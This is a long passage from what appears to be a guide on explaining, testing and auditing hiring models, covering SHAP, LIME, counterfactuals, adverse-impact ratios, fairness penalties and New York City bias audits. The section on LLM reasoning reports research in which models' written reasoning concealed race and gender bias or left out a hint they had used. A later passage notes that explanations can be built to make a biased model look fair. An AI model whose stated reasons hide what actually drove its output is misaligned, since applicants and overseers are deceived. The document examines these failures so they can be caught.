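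People have to supply that missing part by listening to the call. Each year, trained raters could score 200 randomly chosen calls, and the company could correlate their ratings with the software's for each competency. If the true correlation is 0.66, a sample of 200 would usually give a result within 0.08 of it. This check is better evidence for the system as a whole than for any single score. At a correlation of 0.66, if the software gave an applicant 0.2 for composure, a human rater could plausibly give anything from about -1.3 to 1.6. Part of that range reflects disagreement among raters, but an applicant who asks for a review still has good reason to want a person to listen.

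The competency scores also have to differ enough to be worth reporting separately. In Liff and colleagues' system, scores for different competencies correlated 0.58 on average. If the correlation of 0.72 between repeat interviews is a fair measure of reliability, the correlation corrected for measurement error is about 0.8. The scores would then mostly reflect the general quality of the answers. Telling an applicant "your composure was weak, but your problem solving was fine" is justified only if the gap between the two scores is larger than chance would often produce.

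Amazon's researchers found strong overlap in their human ratings, and the network made the overlap worse. The raters were also less reliable than the article suggests. One psychologist's ratings had a reliability of only 0.21 to 0.29, but the article gives 0.91 to 0.94 for averages. Those figures fit an average of all 40 psychologists in the study, but at most six rated any one person, and an average of six would have a reliability of about 0.61 to 0.71. A buyer who sees a very high reliability should ask how many raters the figure was calculated for.

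The same approach works for résumés. Sajjadiani and colleagues (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Translate Applicant Work History Into Predictors of Performance and Turnover*, studied 16,071 applicants for public-school teaching jobs. Their software turned job descriptions and stated reasons for leaving into a few named measures, such as how relevant an applicant's experience was and whether they had tended to leave jobs for better ones or to escape bad ones. Applicants with relevant experience or a history of moving to better jobs tended to have better outcomes, while those with a history of escaping bad jobs tended to have worse ones. Campion notes that the article shows what applicants wrote about leaving and the scores their answers received. A recruiter can check such a score, and disagree with it, by reading one sentence.

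Making a model work through named scores does not necessarily reduce its accuracy. *I am empathetic and dutiful, and so will make a good salesman* (Malik and Goecke, 2022) tested this with about 5,000 short videos. Predicting directly from the transcript whether a viewer would invite the speaker to an interview gave an accuracy of 0.837, where 1 is perfect. Estimating five personality traits first, and then predicting from those alone, gave 0.849. This was an easy case, because viewers' impressions of the five traits accounted for about 91% of the variation in their interview ratings. The study used first impressions and had no data on job performance, which may depend on things that no list of competencies includes. An employer with enough performance data should also train a direct model and compare the two on the same people.

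### Whether an LLM's reasons are its real ones

Suppose an LLM explains an applicant's score by writing that the applicant "did not check whether the customer was satisfied". Anybody can check this against the transcript of the call, but the transcript cannot confirm that the omission lowered the score. Whether it did is a matter of what NIST calls explanation accuracy, and an LLM can get this wrong even when every fact it mentions is right.

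An LLM produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. Reasons given after a score therefore cannot have influenced it, and may be only a plausible defence of it. Asking for the reasons first allows them to affect the score, but something the LLM never mentions can still affect both the reasons and the score.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked leading commercial and open models to decide which candidates to interview, and varied the names to suggest a different race or gender. Earlier tests had suggested that telling models not to discriminate was enough to prevent bias. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and a demand to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates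 and women over men. Subtler clues, such as a candidate's college, could have the same effect. The models' written reasoning did not mention race or gender, so a recruiter could not have detected the bias by reading it.

The problem also occurs outside hiring. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. These percentages may not hold for newer models, but an employer still can't assume that a model's reasoning is complete just because it is long and sensible.

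A call centre in Vienna that gave an applicant an LLM's reasons without testing them might therefore breach the GDPR, because a fluent explanation may not describe the procedure "actually applied" to their data.

The company can test the LLM's stated reasons by changing the answer. If the stated reason for losing points is that the applicant didn't check that the customer was satisfied, the company can add that check to a copy of the transcript, leave everything else alone and score it again. The score should rise, but it should stay the same if only the name changes. An LLM may give slightly different scores to an identical answer, so the company should score each version several times and compare the averages. Passing these tests shows that the stated reasons affected the score, but it can't rule out influences the company didn't test.

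A safer design asks the LLM narrow questions about the transcript rather than for an overall score. The questions cover points such as whether the applicant apologised, found the right account and confirmed that the problem was solved, and the LLM must support each "yes" with a quotation. A points card then turns the answers into a score. The card shows the real reasons for the total, because nothing else enters the calculation. The LLM can still misread the call or be influenced by a name the company forgot to remove, but a reviewer can find a wrong answer by reading a page of transcript.

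## Explaining an opaque model after it is built

An employer that uses an opaque model to combine test scores or rate written answers needs a second method to explain an applicant's score. *Explainable AI in employment decision-making* (Fabeyo, 2025) reviewed 22 works on hiring and found that SHAP and LIME were the most common methods, while counterfactual explanations were less common. These methods and surrogate models can all work by running many applications through the opaque model and recording its scores, so nobody has to examine its internal workings.

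A model simple enough to check by hand shows what each method gets right. Suppose the call centre's formula also has an interaction:

predicted performance = 0.25W + 0.20I + 0.10C + 0.10WI

Our applicant did well on the simulated call (W = 0.8) and rather badly in the interview (I = -0.5), so the new term subtracts 0.04 and the score falls from 0.12 to 0.08. If the predictors are independent and follow normal curves with a mean of 0, the cut-off for the 100 jobs rises from 0.43 to about 0.46. Suppose too that the company can see only the scores, not the formula.

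### Surrogate models and LIME

A surrogate is an interpretable model that an analyst fits to the opaque model's scores instead of to supervisors' ratings. The analyst scores many applications with the opaque model, fits a regression or a small decision tree to those scores, and then checks how closely the surrogate reproduces the opaque model's scores on other applications. Researchers call this closeness fidelity.

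A linear surrogate for the call centre's model would be 0.25W + 0.20I + 0.10C. It would account for 92% of the variation in the scores but still get individual scores wrong. It would give our applicant 0.12 instead of 0.08, and it would give someone two standard deviations above average on both the call and the interview, and average in conscientiousness, 0.90 instead of 1.30. A buyer should ask how large the errors get, especially near the cut-off, as well as how high the average fidelity is. If the errors are too small to matter anywhere, the company might as well use the surrogate instead of the opaque model.

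LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, fits a surrogate to the region around one applicant:

1. Generate several thousand artificial applicants with varied results.
2. Score them all with the opaque model.
3. Give more weight to those who resemble the real applicant.
4. Fit a short linear formula to the weighted scores, and report its weights as the explanation.

The method looks for the simple formula g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is g's error in reproducing the opaque model f, π is the set of similarity weights, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

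Whoever uses LIME has to decide how similar an artificial applicant must be to the real one to count. If only very similar ones count, LIME gives our applicant weights of about 0.20 for the work sample, 0.28 for the interview and 0.10 for conscientiousness, so the interview looks most important. If all of them count equally, the weights are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10, and the work sample looks most important. At a setting in between (a width of about 1.3 standard deviations), the work sample and the interview both get 0.23. The model and the applicant are the same in all three cases. Researchers have proposed principled ways to choose this setting, but an applicant who receives only the result can't tell which setting the company used.

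### SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) used them in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* to divide a model's score among its predictors.

Imagine that the company learns our applicant's results one at a time. Before it knows anything, its best guess at the score is the average, 0. The work sample raises the guess to 0.20, the interview then lowers it to 0.06, and the questionnaire raises it to 0.08. In this order, the interview takes away 0.14. If the company had learned the interview result first, it would have taken away only 0.10. SHAP removes the dependence on order by averaging over all possible orders:

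φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n - |S| - 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) - v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of predictor i, n is the number of predictors, and the sum runs over every set S of the other predictors. The value v(S) is the average score when the predictors in S keep the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among applicants in general. The fraction before the difference is the share of orders in which exactly the predictors in S come before i. For the work sample, the calculation is:

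| Results already known (S) | Share of orders | v(S) | v(S) with W added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| I | 1/6 | -0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| I and C | 1/3 | -0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The weighted average of the differences is 0.18 for the work sample, -0.12 for the interview and 0.02 for conscientiousness. These add up to 0.08. SHAP has split the interaction's -0.04 equally between the work sample and the interview.

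Lundberg and Lee proved that only this rule meets three requirements: the contributions add up to the score, a missing predictor gets zero, and a predictor never loses credit when the model changes to depend on it more. These requirements are sensible, but they don't specify how to define v(S), and the three contributions don't show whether the model contained an interaction. Three predictors form 8 sets and thirty form more than a billion, so software for arbitrary models estimates the values from a sample of sets.

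People can easily mistake a SHAP value for the effect of a change. Our applicant might reason that an interview rating of -0.5 lowered the score by 0.12, so each standard deviation adds 0.24 and a rating of 1.08 was needed. In fact, 0.86 would have been enough. A SHAP value can even have the opposite sign to the effect of a change. For someone with W = 1 and a disastrous interview (I = -3), the work sample has a SHAP value of +0.10, although a better work sample would have lowered that person's score. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, found the same reversal in a model of heart disease. A plot of SHAP values suggested that a patient's predicted risk would rise with age, but it fell. The problem doesn't arise in additive models such as GAMs, but these don't need SHAP, because their SHAP values are just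 the model's own curves.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation shows an applicant what different results would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed these explanations to help people understand, contest or alter automated decisions. The software starts from the applicant's results, searches for a small change that would bring the score to the cut-off, and rescores the altered application to confirm that it passes.

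Our applicant would have passed with a work-sample score of 2.70, but only about one applicant in 290 scores that high. An interview rating of 0.86 would also have been enough, and about one in five applicants achieves that. So would a work-sample score of 1.2 together with an interview rating of 0.44. To pass by changing conscientiousness alone, the applicant would have needed a score of 4.0, which almost nobody has.

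In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) list three common criteria for choosing among counterfactuals: how small the change is, how realistic the result is, and how few predictors change. These criteria can conflict, and there may be many candidates. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in a credit dataset with 20 predictors.

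Applicants also tend to infer more from a counterfactual than is warranted. Günther and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a customer to save another $10,000. She will assume that saving even more would also work, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. Either assumption can be wrong if the model is a random forest, where a further improvement can turn a pass into a fail. In hiring, the cut-off can also move if the employer selects the top hundred applicants, because the hundredth-best score depends on who else applies.

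### Why the methods disagree

All four methods can give our applicant a correct answer, and the answers look quite different.

| Method | What the figures mean | Work sample | Interview | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear surrogate | Terms of a formula that approximates the model | 0.20 | -0.10 | 0.02 |
| LIME, close neighbours only | Change in score per standard deviation | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
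| SHAP | Contribution compared with the average applicant | 0.18 | -0.12 | 0.02 |
| Counterfactual | Result needed if the other two stay the same | 2.70 | 0.86 | 4.00 |

SHAP gives the work sample the largest contribution, while LIME and the counterfactuals single out the interview. The work sample contributed most because it was good, but the applicant had more to gain from a better interview. A small contribution can also change the decision. An applicant who scored 0.47 would have missed the cut-off without the 0.02 contributed by conscientiousness. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that the size of the contributions did not identify which hiring decisions had changed.

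Explanation methods often disagree. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one person's result from one income model, and the methods ranked different predictors as the most important. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which typical correlations between their rankings were below 0.5. The paper argues that much of this disagreement is expected because the methods calculate different quantities. Before calling a disagreement real, an analyst should check that both methods explain the same output with the same predictors, treat missing predictors the same way, use the same comparison group, and draw enough samples for a stable estimate.

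Using a different model can also change the reasons for a decision without changing the decision itself. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction for the same person, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, the three most important predictors differed by at least one, and in 8.0% the two lists had nothing in common. Each explanation may still be accurate, because the models really do differ. But if the company chose between two equally valid models more or less at random, the reasons it gives the applicant depend on that choice.

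### What makes an explanation unreliable

When predictors are correlated, SHAP values depend on how the method treats a missing predictor. Suppose a model's score is 0.30 times the listening rating and does not use the patience rating, the two ratings correlate 0.80, and an applicant scores 1.0 on both. Interventional SHAP varies a missing predictor independently of the others, and it correctly gives listening 0.30 and patience 0. Observational SHAP takes into account that a patient applicant is probably a good listener, so it gives listening 0.18 and patience 0.12. The observational values show which ratings carry information about the score, but an applicant would wrongly conclude from them that patience had raised the score.

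Interventional SHAP is the better choice for explaining what a model did, but it relies on the model's scores for combinations of traits that hardly ever occur, such as excellent listening skills with no patience. An opaque model's output for such combinations may be arbitrary. *RelShap* (2026) tested this with an artificial rule that depended only on whether someone was over 50, except when the person's age and stage of life contradicted each other, which never happened in the real cases. As the researchers increased the output for these impossible cases, a common version of SHAP shifted more and more credit from age to stage of life. When two predictors are highly correlated, the company would do better to report their combined contribution.

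SHAP values also depend on the comparison group. In the original formula without the interaction, the SHAP value for the work sample is 0.25 × (0.8 - the group's average), which is +0.20 compared with all applicants and -0.13 compared with the people hired. Bordt and colleagues constructed an example in which changing the comparison group moved almost all the credit from one predictor to another. An explanation is therefore incomplete without its comparison group.

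Some explanations change a lot after a small change in the applicant's data. In the heart-disease model, Günther and colleagues found similar patients of nearly the same age whose SHAP values for age had opposite signs. But a stable explanation can still misrepresent the model. For example, a template that gave every applicant the same reason would be perfectly stable. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), LIME was the most stable of three methods but reflected the models poorly.

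*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, shows why a single explanation reveals so little about a complex model. It starts with all the models that could have produced a given score, then keeps only those that would also have produced the given explanation. It calls the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex in a precise statistical sense. SHAP values fail this test if the model could be any decision tree, but pass if the tree must be shallow. Counterfactuals pass if the score can't change faster than some known rate. The result concerns what an explanation guarantees when the recipient knows almost nothing about the model. A vendor can therefore make its explanations more useful by committing to limits on the model, for example that a better interview never lowers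 a score.

Some misleading explanations are deliberate. Researchers have shown that a developer can build a biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations make it look unbiased. Hinns and colleagues found that outside auditors can rarely tell when a company has picked a convenient counterfactual from many valid ones.

### Reasons for a score and causes of performance

A post-hoc explanation can describe the model accurately and still be wrong about what makes someone good at the job. "Your interview lowered your score by 0.12" describes the model's calculation, but whatever made the interview weak would not necessarily have made the applicant a worse agent. Interview ratings might predict performance mainly because people with call-centre experience interview well. An applicant who paid a coach and raised their rating to 0.86 would then pass without becoming any better at the work.

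Bordt and colleagues give the example of a medical model that has data on patients' age but not on whether they smoke. It may link a disease to age, and smoking could not appear in any explanation of the model. The researchers also trained one model on real medical data and another on the same data with random outcomes, and the SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart. A manager who finds an explanation plausible has therefore learned very little about whether the model works. Testing that requires a validation study, and testing a claim about causes requires an experiment, such as training some agents in the skill and comparing their later performance with that of the others.

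### Tests a buyer can run

A buyer can test whether an explanation is accurate, in NIST's sense, without seeing the vendor's code, as long as the vendor lets the buyer run altered applications through the model and see their scores.

The easiest way to test an explanation is to change the predictors it names and rescore the applicant. Our applicant's score would fall by 0.16 with an average work sample, rise by 0.14 with an average interview, and fall by 0.02 with average conscientiousness. SHAP's figures for these predictors were 0.18, -0.12 and 0.02, so their order and directions are right, and the small differences come from how SHAP splits the interaction. If changing the interview had hardly moved the score, the explanation would be wrong. For a counterfactual, the buyer should rescore the applicant with the suggested change and with some slightly larger ones, to check that those pass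 too.

The buyer should repeat this for a few hundred applicants, including many near the cut-off. If the explanation failed for 12 of 200, the true failure rate would probably be between 3% and 10%. A vendor's results from another employer are a poor substitute, because failure rates can differ between datasets. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each failed a test of faithfulness in 6% of cases on housing data, but on wine data SHAP failed in 26% and LIME in 20%.

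Altering one predictor at a time can produce unrealistic applicants, which gives the test the same weakness as interventional SHAP. The vendor can avoid this by removing a predictor from the data, refitting the model and measuring how far validity falls. If the call centre's formula described real performance exactly, validity would fall from 0.35 to 0.22 without the work sample, to 0.27 without the interview and to 0.34 without the questionnaire. But the refitted model may use the remaining predictors differently from the original. Without the listening rating, it could use patience instead, and validity would barely change even if the original model had depended heavily on listening. Refitting shows which information is hard to replace, so it can support an explanation of the whole model but can't confirm the reasons for one applicant's result.

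Accuracy after refitting can also mislead when the explanation keeps different predictors for different people. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes software that kept one pixel of each handwritten digit, from which a second model identified the digit with 96% accuracy. One pixel can't show what a digit looks like, but the software had already recognised the digit, and its choice of pixel worked as a code for the answer. Similarly, a method that named the interview for everyone rejected and the work sample for everyone hired would look very accurate after refitting. Jethani and colleagues avoid this by training a separate model on data with randomly chosen predictors missing, and using that model to judge the explanations.

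Planting a known rule gives the clearest result, because the buyer knows the right answer. The vendor keeps the applicants' real predictor values, replaces the performance ratings with scores from a formula the buyer has chosen, and fits and explains its model as usual. With the formula above and uncorrelated predictors, SHAP should give our applicant about 0.18, -0.12 and 0.02. The buyer can also add a column of random numbers, which should get almost no credit. The buyer should first check that the new model reproduces the planted scores, since an explanation that looks wrong might accurately describe a model that never learned the rule. Passing shows that the method can find that kind of rule, but the real model may contain rules that are harder to find.

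Finally, the buyer can run a second method and rerun the first with a different random sample. *XALIGN* (2026) argues that disagreement between methods can reveal something about the model. If SHAP and LIME rank the predictors differently for an applicant, for example, the cause may be an interaction that the company should know about.

### Whether a post-hoc explanation is enough

Campion writes that worries about explaining machine learning in hiring "may be exaggerated". He points to the variables and weights that employers can inspect, as well as SHAP plots, sample answers with their scores, and correlations between the scores and established tests. A text model may count thousands of words and phrases, but he thinks an HR manager could understand them in a couple of hours.

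This answer is reasonable for a validation psychologist, who wants to know what a model measures across all applicants, but weaker for a rejected applicant who wants to know why. A list of words doesn't show how an opaque model combined them, and a correlation with an established test doesn't explain any individual's score. For SHAP plots, Campion cites a paper by Bordt and von Luxburg, two of the critics. One of its results is that a SHAP value depends only on its own predictor when the model is additive.

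Bordt and colleagues object to using post-hoc methods when interests conflict, as they say happens in job applications. They accept that these methods help when everyone wants the same thing, as when a vendor's engineers look for errors in their own model. A rejected applicant may want to challenge the decision, while the company would prefer an explanation that nobody can challenge. The company also chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group. Since a complex model has no single true reason for a score, an outsider can't show that any plausible choice was wrong. An examiner with access to the model could catch an explanation that contradicts it, but Bordt and colleagues say the examiner should ignore the explanations and test the model directly.

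According to Jotwell, the legal scholars Babic and Cohen raise the related objection that applicants who compare their explanations may find that the company seems to have judged them by different rules. Both explanations could be truthful, because a model with interactions gives the interview more weight for some people than for others, but this would be hard to explain to the applicants.

The best reply to the critics is that some questions about an opaque model have a single right answer. For example, anyone who can rescore an application can check whether it would have passed with an interview rating of 0.86 and everything else the same. The question of how much the interview mattered has several answers, as the four methods show, but a company can remove most of its freedom to choose among them by fixing the method, the settings and the comparison group before it sees any applicants.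 Hinns and colleagues recommend this kind of standardisation over trying to detect manipulation afterwards. Detection isn't hopeless, though, since *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports a quality score that consistently rated correct explanations above misleading ones. Direct testing by an examiner, however thorough, gives the rejected applicant no explanation, and the GDPR requires some form of one when a decision is solely automated.

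Critics can answer that all these safeguards depend on access to the model. An applicant receives one explanation, can't rescore anything, and so must trust the company or somebody who has examined its model. This seems right, so an explanation that the company produces and nobody else can check should carry little weight in a dispute.

Some of the critics have since moved towards a compromise. In 2026, Bordt and von Luxburg joined Günther and colleagues in proposing explanation cards, which state how far an explanation holds and what the reader may not conclude from it. A card for our applicant might say that they would have passed at this year's cut-off with an interview rating of 1.0 or higher, as long as the work sample stayed above 0.69 and the questionnaire result did not change. The company has to calculate those limits, so the applicant no longer has to guess them. If the advice holds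 only within a tiny range, the card shows that it is worthless. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether cards prevent misunderstandings, and the company still writes the card. An employer that wants its explanations to survive a challenge should therefore keep a copy of the exact model and cut-off behind each decision, and let an independent reviewer rescore applications with them.

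## Checking group differences and auditing the model

An employer could explain every score accurately and still select one group of applicants at a much lower rate than another. An explanation of one person's score can't show this, so the employer has to compare the percentage of applicants who pass in each group.

### The four-fifths calculation

Suppose the call centre uses its score as a first screen, which passes 200 of the 600 applicants from one group and 80 of the 400 from another. The selection rates are 33.3% and 20%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.60. Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, American agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. To reach 0.80, the screen would have had to pass at least 107 people from the second group.

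The rule is a rough guide and does not define discrimination. Its official source, the Guidelines, may also be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its plan to rescind them to the White House for review. Even then, employers would still need the calculation for private and state lawsuits.

With few applicants, the ratio can be low by chance. If the screen had passed 10 of 30 applicants from one group and 4 of 20 from the other, the ratio would again be 0.60, but a gap that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. With 1,000 applicants, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

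The ratio also depends on the cut-off. If scores in both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, selection rates of 33.3% and 20% imply that the groups' average scores differ by 0.41 standard deviations. The same scores would give these results at other cut-offs:

| Share of all applicants who pass | First group (600) | Second group (400) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 508 | 292 | 0.86 |
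| 50% | 339 | 161 | 0.71 |
| 28% | 200 | 80 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 76 | 24 | 0.47 |

A vendor's statement that its tool "passes the four-fifths rule" therefore means little unless the vendor gives the cut-off.

Anyone with the pass counts can calculate the ratio, whether the decisions came from a points card, a neural network or a manager. But the ratio doesn't show what caused the gap or whether the employer can justify it.

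### Finding the cause of a gap

With an interpretable model, the company can trace the gap to particular predictors. In a weighted sum, each predictor contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages. Suppose the call centre finds the following:

| Predictor | Difference between groups (standard deviations) | Weight | Contribution to the gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
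| Work sample | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| Structured interview | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.013 |
| Total | | | 0.138 |

The interview causes nearly three quarters of the gap. The company can check whether its interview questions match the job analysis, and whether interviewers mark candidates down for something irrelevant, such as an accent.

It should also check whether the same score goes with the same performance in both groups. Psychologists usually test this by fitting

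performance = b₀ + b₁(score) + b₂(group) + b₃(score × group)

If b₂ or b₃ differs from zero, the score has predictive bias, meaning a single formula for both groups predicts too high for one or too low for the other. For example, if agents from the second group performed better than their scores predicted, the interview might be underrating them. This test takes the supervisors' ratings as correct, so it can't detect a bias that supervisors and interviewers share.

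The company can then calculate what it would lose by relying less on the interview. The figures in this table are based on the assumptions that the screen still passes 280 people and that the predictors are uncorrelated within each group.

| Weight on the interview | Validity | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.27 | 0.84 |

Dropping the interview would bring the ratio above 0.80, but it would cost about $116,000 a year for 100 hires under the assumptions used earlier to value a gain in validity. The company should first try training the interviewers or having them rate transcripts instead of voices, since either might narrow the gap without reducing validity.

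An analyst can approximate all this for an opaque model. The differences between the groups' average SHAP values also add up to the gap in average scores, and the vendor can refit the model, leaving out one predictor at a time. But both methods can mislead when predictors are correlated, and neither helps much if the inputs are unnamed numbers that a network produced from an interview.

Text is especially likely to contain proxies. *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company whose managers rate men lower than women. A model trained on those ratings may learn to reward the phrase "my husband", because it suggests the speaker is a woman. A person could find and delete the phrase's weight in a regression on word counts, but in a neural network the same information could be spread over hundreds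 of numbers.

### Models adjusted to reduce group differences

A vendor can also train a model to produce smaller group differences without looking for their cause. Rottman and colleagues, who all worked for HireVue, tested two ways of doing this on video interviews with 32,989 applicants for teaching jobs. The organisation had hired 13,518 of them and recorded a rating of each hire's perceived quality as a teacher. The models used only the transcripts, which gave 16,285 predictors, most of them single words.

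The more successful method adds a penalty to ridge regression. It looks for the weights that minimise

Σ(actual rating - predicted rating)² + αΣ(weight)² + βΣ(group's average prediction - overall average prediction)²

The last sum runs over groups defined by race, sex and age. A larger β makes the groups' average scores more alike. The software needs people's group labels only while it is learning the weights. The impact ratios in the table below are calculated from the published differences, assuming that a third of white applicants pass.

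| β | Validity | Black–white difference in scores (standard deviations) | Implied impact ratio | Overprediction of Black teachers' ratings (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.617 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.543 | 0.412 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.240 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.501 | 0.128 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.482 | 0.046 | 0.95 | 0.42 |

The first reductions in the group difference lowered validity only slightly. Raising β from 0 to 1 removed more than half of the difference and lowered validity by 0.035. The other method deleted the predictors that added most to group differences relative to their effect on the score. After 4,000 deletions, the difference was 0.073, but validity had fallen to 0.418. Deletion is cruder because it removes a word completely, and the remaining words can still reproduce much of the difference.

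Another employer should not expect the same validities, because they are far above the 0.07 to 0.27 found in other studies of software that scores written or spoken answers, and the criterion was a single proprietary rating. The pattern does seem to hold elsewhere. Speer, Hickman and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection*, tested the penalty in simulations and six real assessment settings. Scores produced with the penalty were about as valid as those from ordinary scoring methods, with less risk of adverse impact.

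#### Why the adjustment creates predictive bias

The last column of the table shows the drawback of giving both groups the same average score. Black teachers' ratings averaged 0.44 standard deviations below white teachers'. When the average scores are equal, Black and white teachers with the same score have different average ratings, so a single prediction formula must be too high for one group or too low for the other.

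Whether this is a fault depends on why the ratings differed. The adjusted scores may be fairer than the ratings if managers underrated Black teachers, but if the ratings were accurate, the adjusted model leaves out a real difference in performance. Rottman and colleagues accept that the right choice depends on the cause, but their data cannot show why the ratings differed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning*, prove a more general result. They show that the best possible trade-off between performance and impact ratio comes from ranking applicants by

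expected performance + λ × (probability of belonging to the lower-scoring group, given the predictors)

The multiplier λ is zero if an ordinary model already meets the employer's target ratio. Otherwise, a stricter target usually requires a larger λ. Applicants' group membership is not an input when the model scores them, so the model estimates it from their results and adds a bonus for resembling the lower-scoring group. The bonus creates predictive bias even if none of the predictors had any.

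Estimating group membership can hurt people it is supposed to help. Suppose a model for the call centre estimates it from the interview alone. An applicant rated -0.5 has about a 45% chance of belonging to the second group, and one rated 2.0 has about a 19% chance. With λ = 0.5, the lower-rated applicant gets a bonus of 0.23 and the higher-rated one gets 0.10, whichever group they belong to. Because everyone gets some bonus, the cut-off rises, and an applicant from the second group who had only just passed because of an excellent interview may now fail.

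In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, this happened to more than 20% of the minority applicants whom an ordinary model would have selected, when the required ratio was at least 0.7. They also found statistically significant predictive bias in about 90% of 4,320 runs. Validity fell from 0.48 to 0.37 as the required ratio rose from 0.3 to 0.7. This loss was much larger than Speer and colleagues' results would suggest, possibly because the simulations used only five predictors, which leaves few ways to reduce the gap without losing useful information.

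Dropping the interview at the call centre would also create some predictive bias. If the original formula is right for both groups, the formula without the interview would understate the difference in their average performance by 0.10 standard deviations. But the company would know what it had changed and why, whereas a penalty can shift thousands of weights at once, and Rottman and colleagues concede that the changes are difficult to interpret. An applicant might then lose points for a word because of the penalty, even though the explanation implies that the word indicates a worse teacher.

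#### Changing the training data

Zhang and colleagues' article also reports an experiment that changed the training data but not the algorithm. Using 2,501 applications to a service company, the researchers trained models to reproduce the company's decisions about who advanced to the next stage. They added copies of successful applications from Black and Hispanic applicants, or artificial applications resembling them, until every group in the training data had the same pass rate. This lowered the accuracy of the most accurate model from 70.6% to 69.3%. Its impact ratio rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for Black applicants and from 0.61 to 0.65 for Hispanic applicants, but both remained below 0.80.

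Campion describes the reductions in both articles as slight, with a slight loss of validity. This is accurate for copying applicants, but Rottman and colleagues' penalty removed up to 93% of the Black–white difference. Campion also cites a study in which software scored applicants' past experience, which the employer had not been using fully. This both improved prediction and reduced adverse impact. An employer with a large gap may therefore gain more from a better predictor than from reweighting the old ones.

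### Why employers can't adjust scores by group

The simplest way to equalise selection rates is to rank each group separately. The call centre could pass the top 28% of each group, or 168 people from the first and 112 from the second. Psychologists call this within-group norming. American public employment offices once did it with a general aptitude test, and a committee of the National Academies recommended that some form of score adjustment continue.

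Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, employers may not adjust scores on employment tests, set different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (quoted in Wisconsin Attorney General, 1992). Ranking racial groups separately is also disparate treatment under Title VII, because two applicants with identical results could get different decisions because of their race. Some published fairness algorithms treat groups separately in this way, by standardising predictors separately for men and women or fitting a different model for each group, so an American employer should not use them for hiring.

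Rottman and colleagues argue that their penalty is lawful because the finished model applies the same weights to everyone and does not use group membership as an input. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but they worked for a vendor with an interest in it. Zhang and colleagues' proof could support a legal challenge, because a model that adds points for resembling a racial group is arguably altering results on the basis of race. An employer should ask the vendor whether it has used such a penalty and, if so, get legal advice before buying the model.

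### What New York City's audits measure

The best-known law on auditing hiring tools is New York City's Local Law 144, which the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced since July 2023. According to DCWP's *AEDT FAQ*, an employer may not use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) in the city without a bias audit and the required notices. An independent auditor must have done the audit within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of it.

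The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The ratios compare selection rates if the tool selects people, or the share of each group scoring above the median if it only scores them. The median comparison can make a tool look better than it is. For example, if the average scores of two groups of 600 and 400 people differed by 0.20 standard deviations, the published ratio would be about 0.85, but an employer that hired the top 10% would have a ratio of about 0.70.

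The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't cover age or disability. It also doesn't require auditors to check whether scores predict performance or can be explained. A tool that assigned random scores would do very well in such an audit. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found one audit in which a random-number function generated the applicants' scores, which was possible because the law allows test data when there is too little real data.

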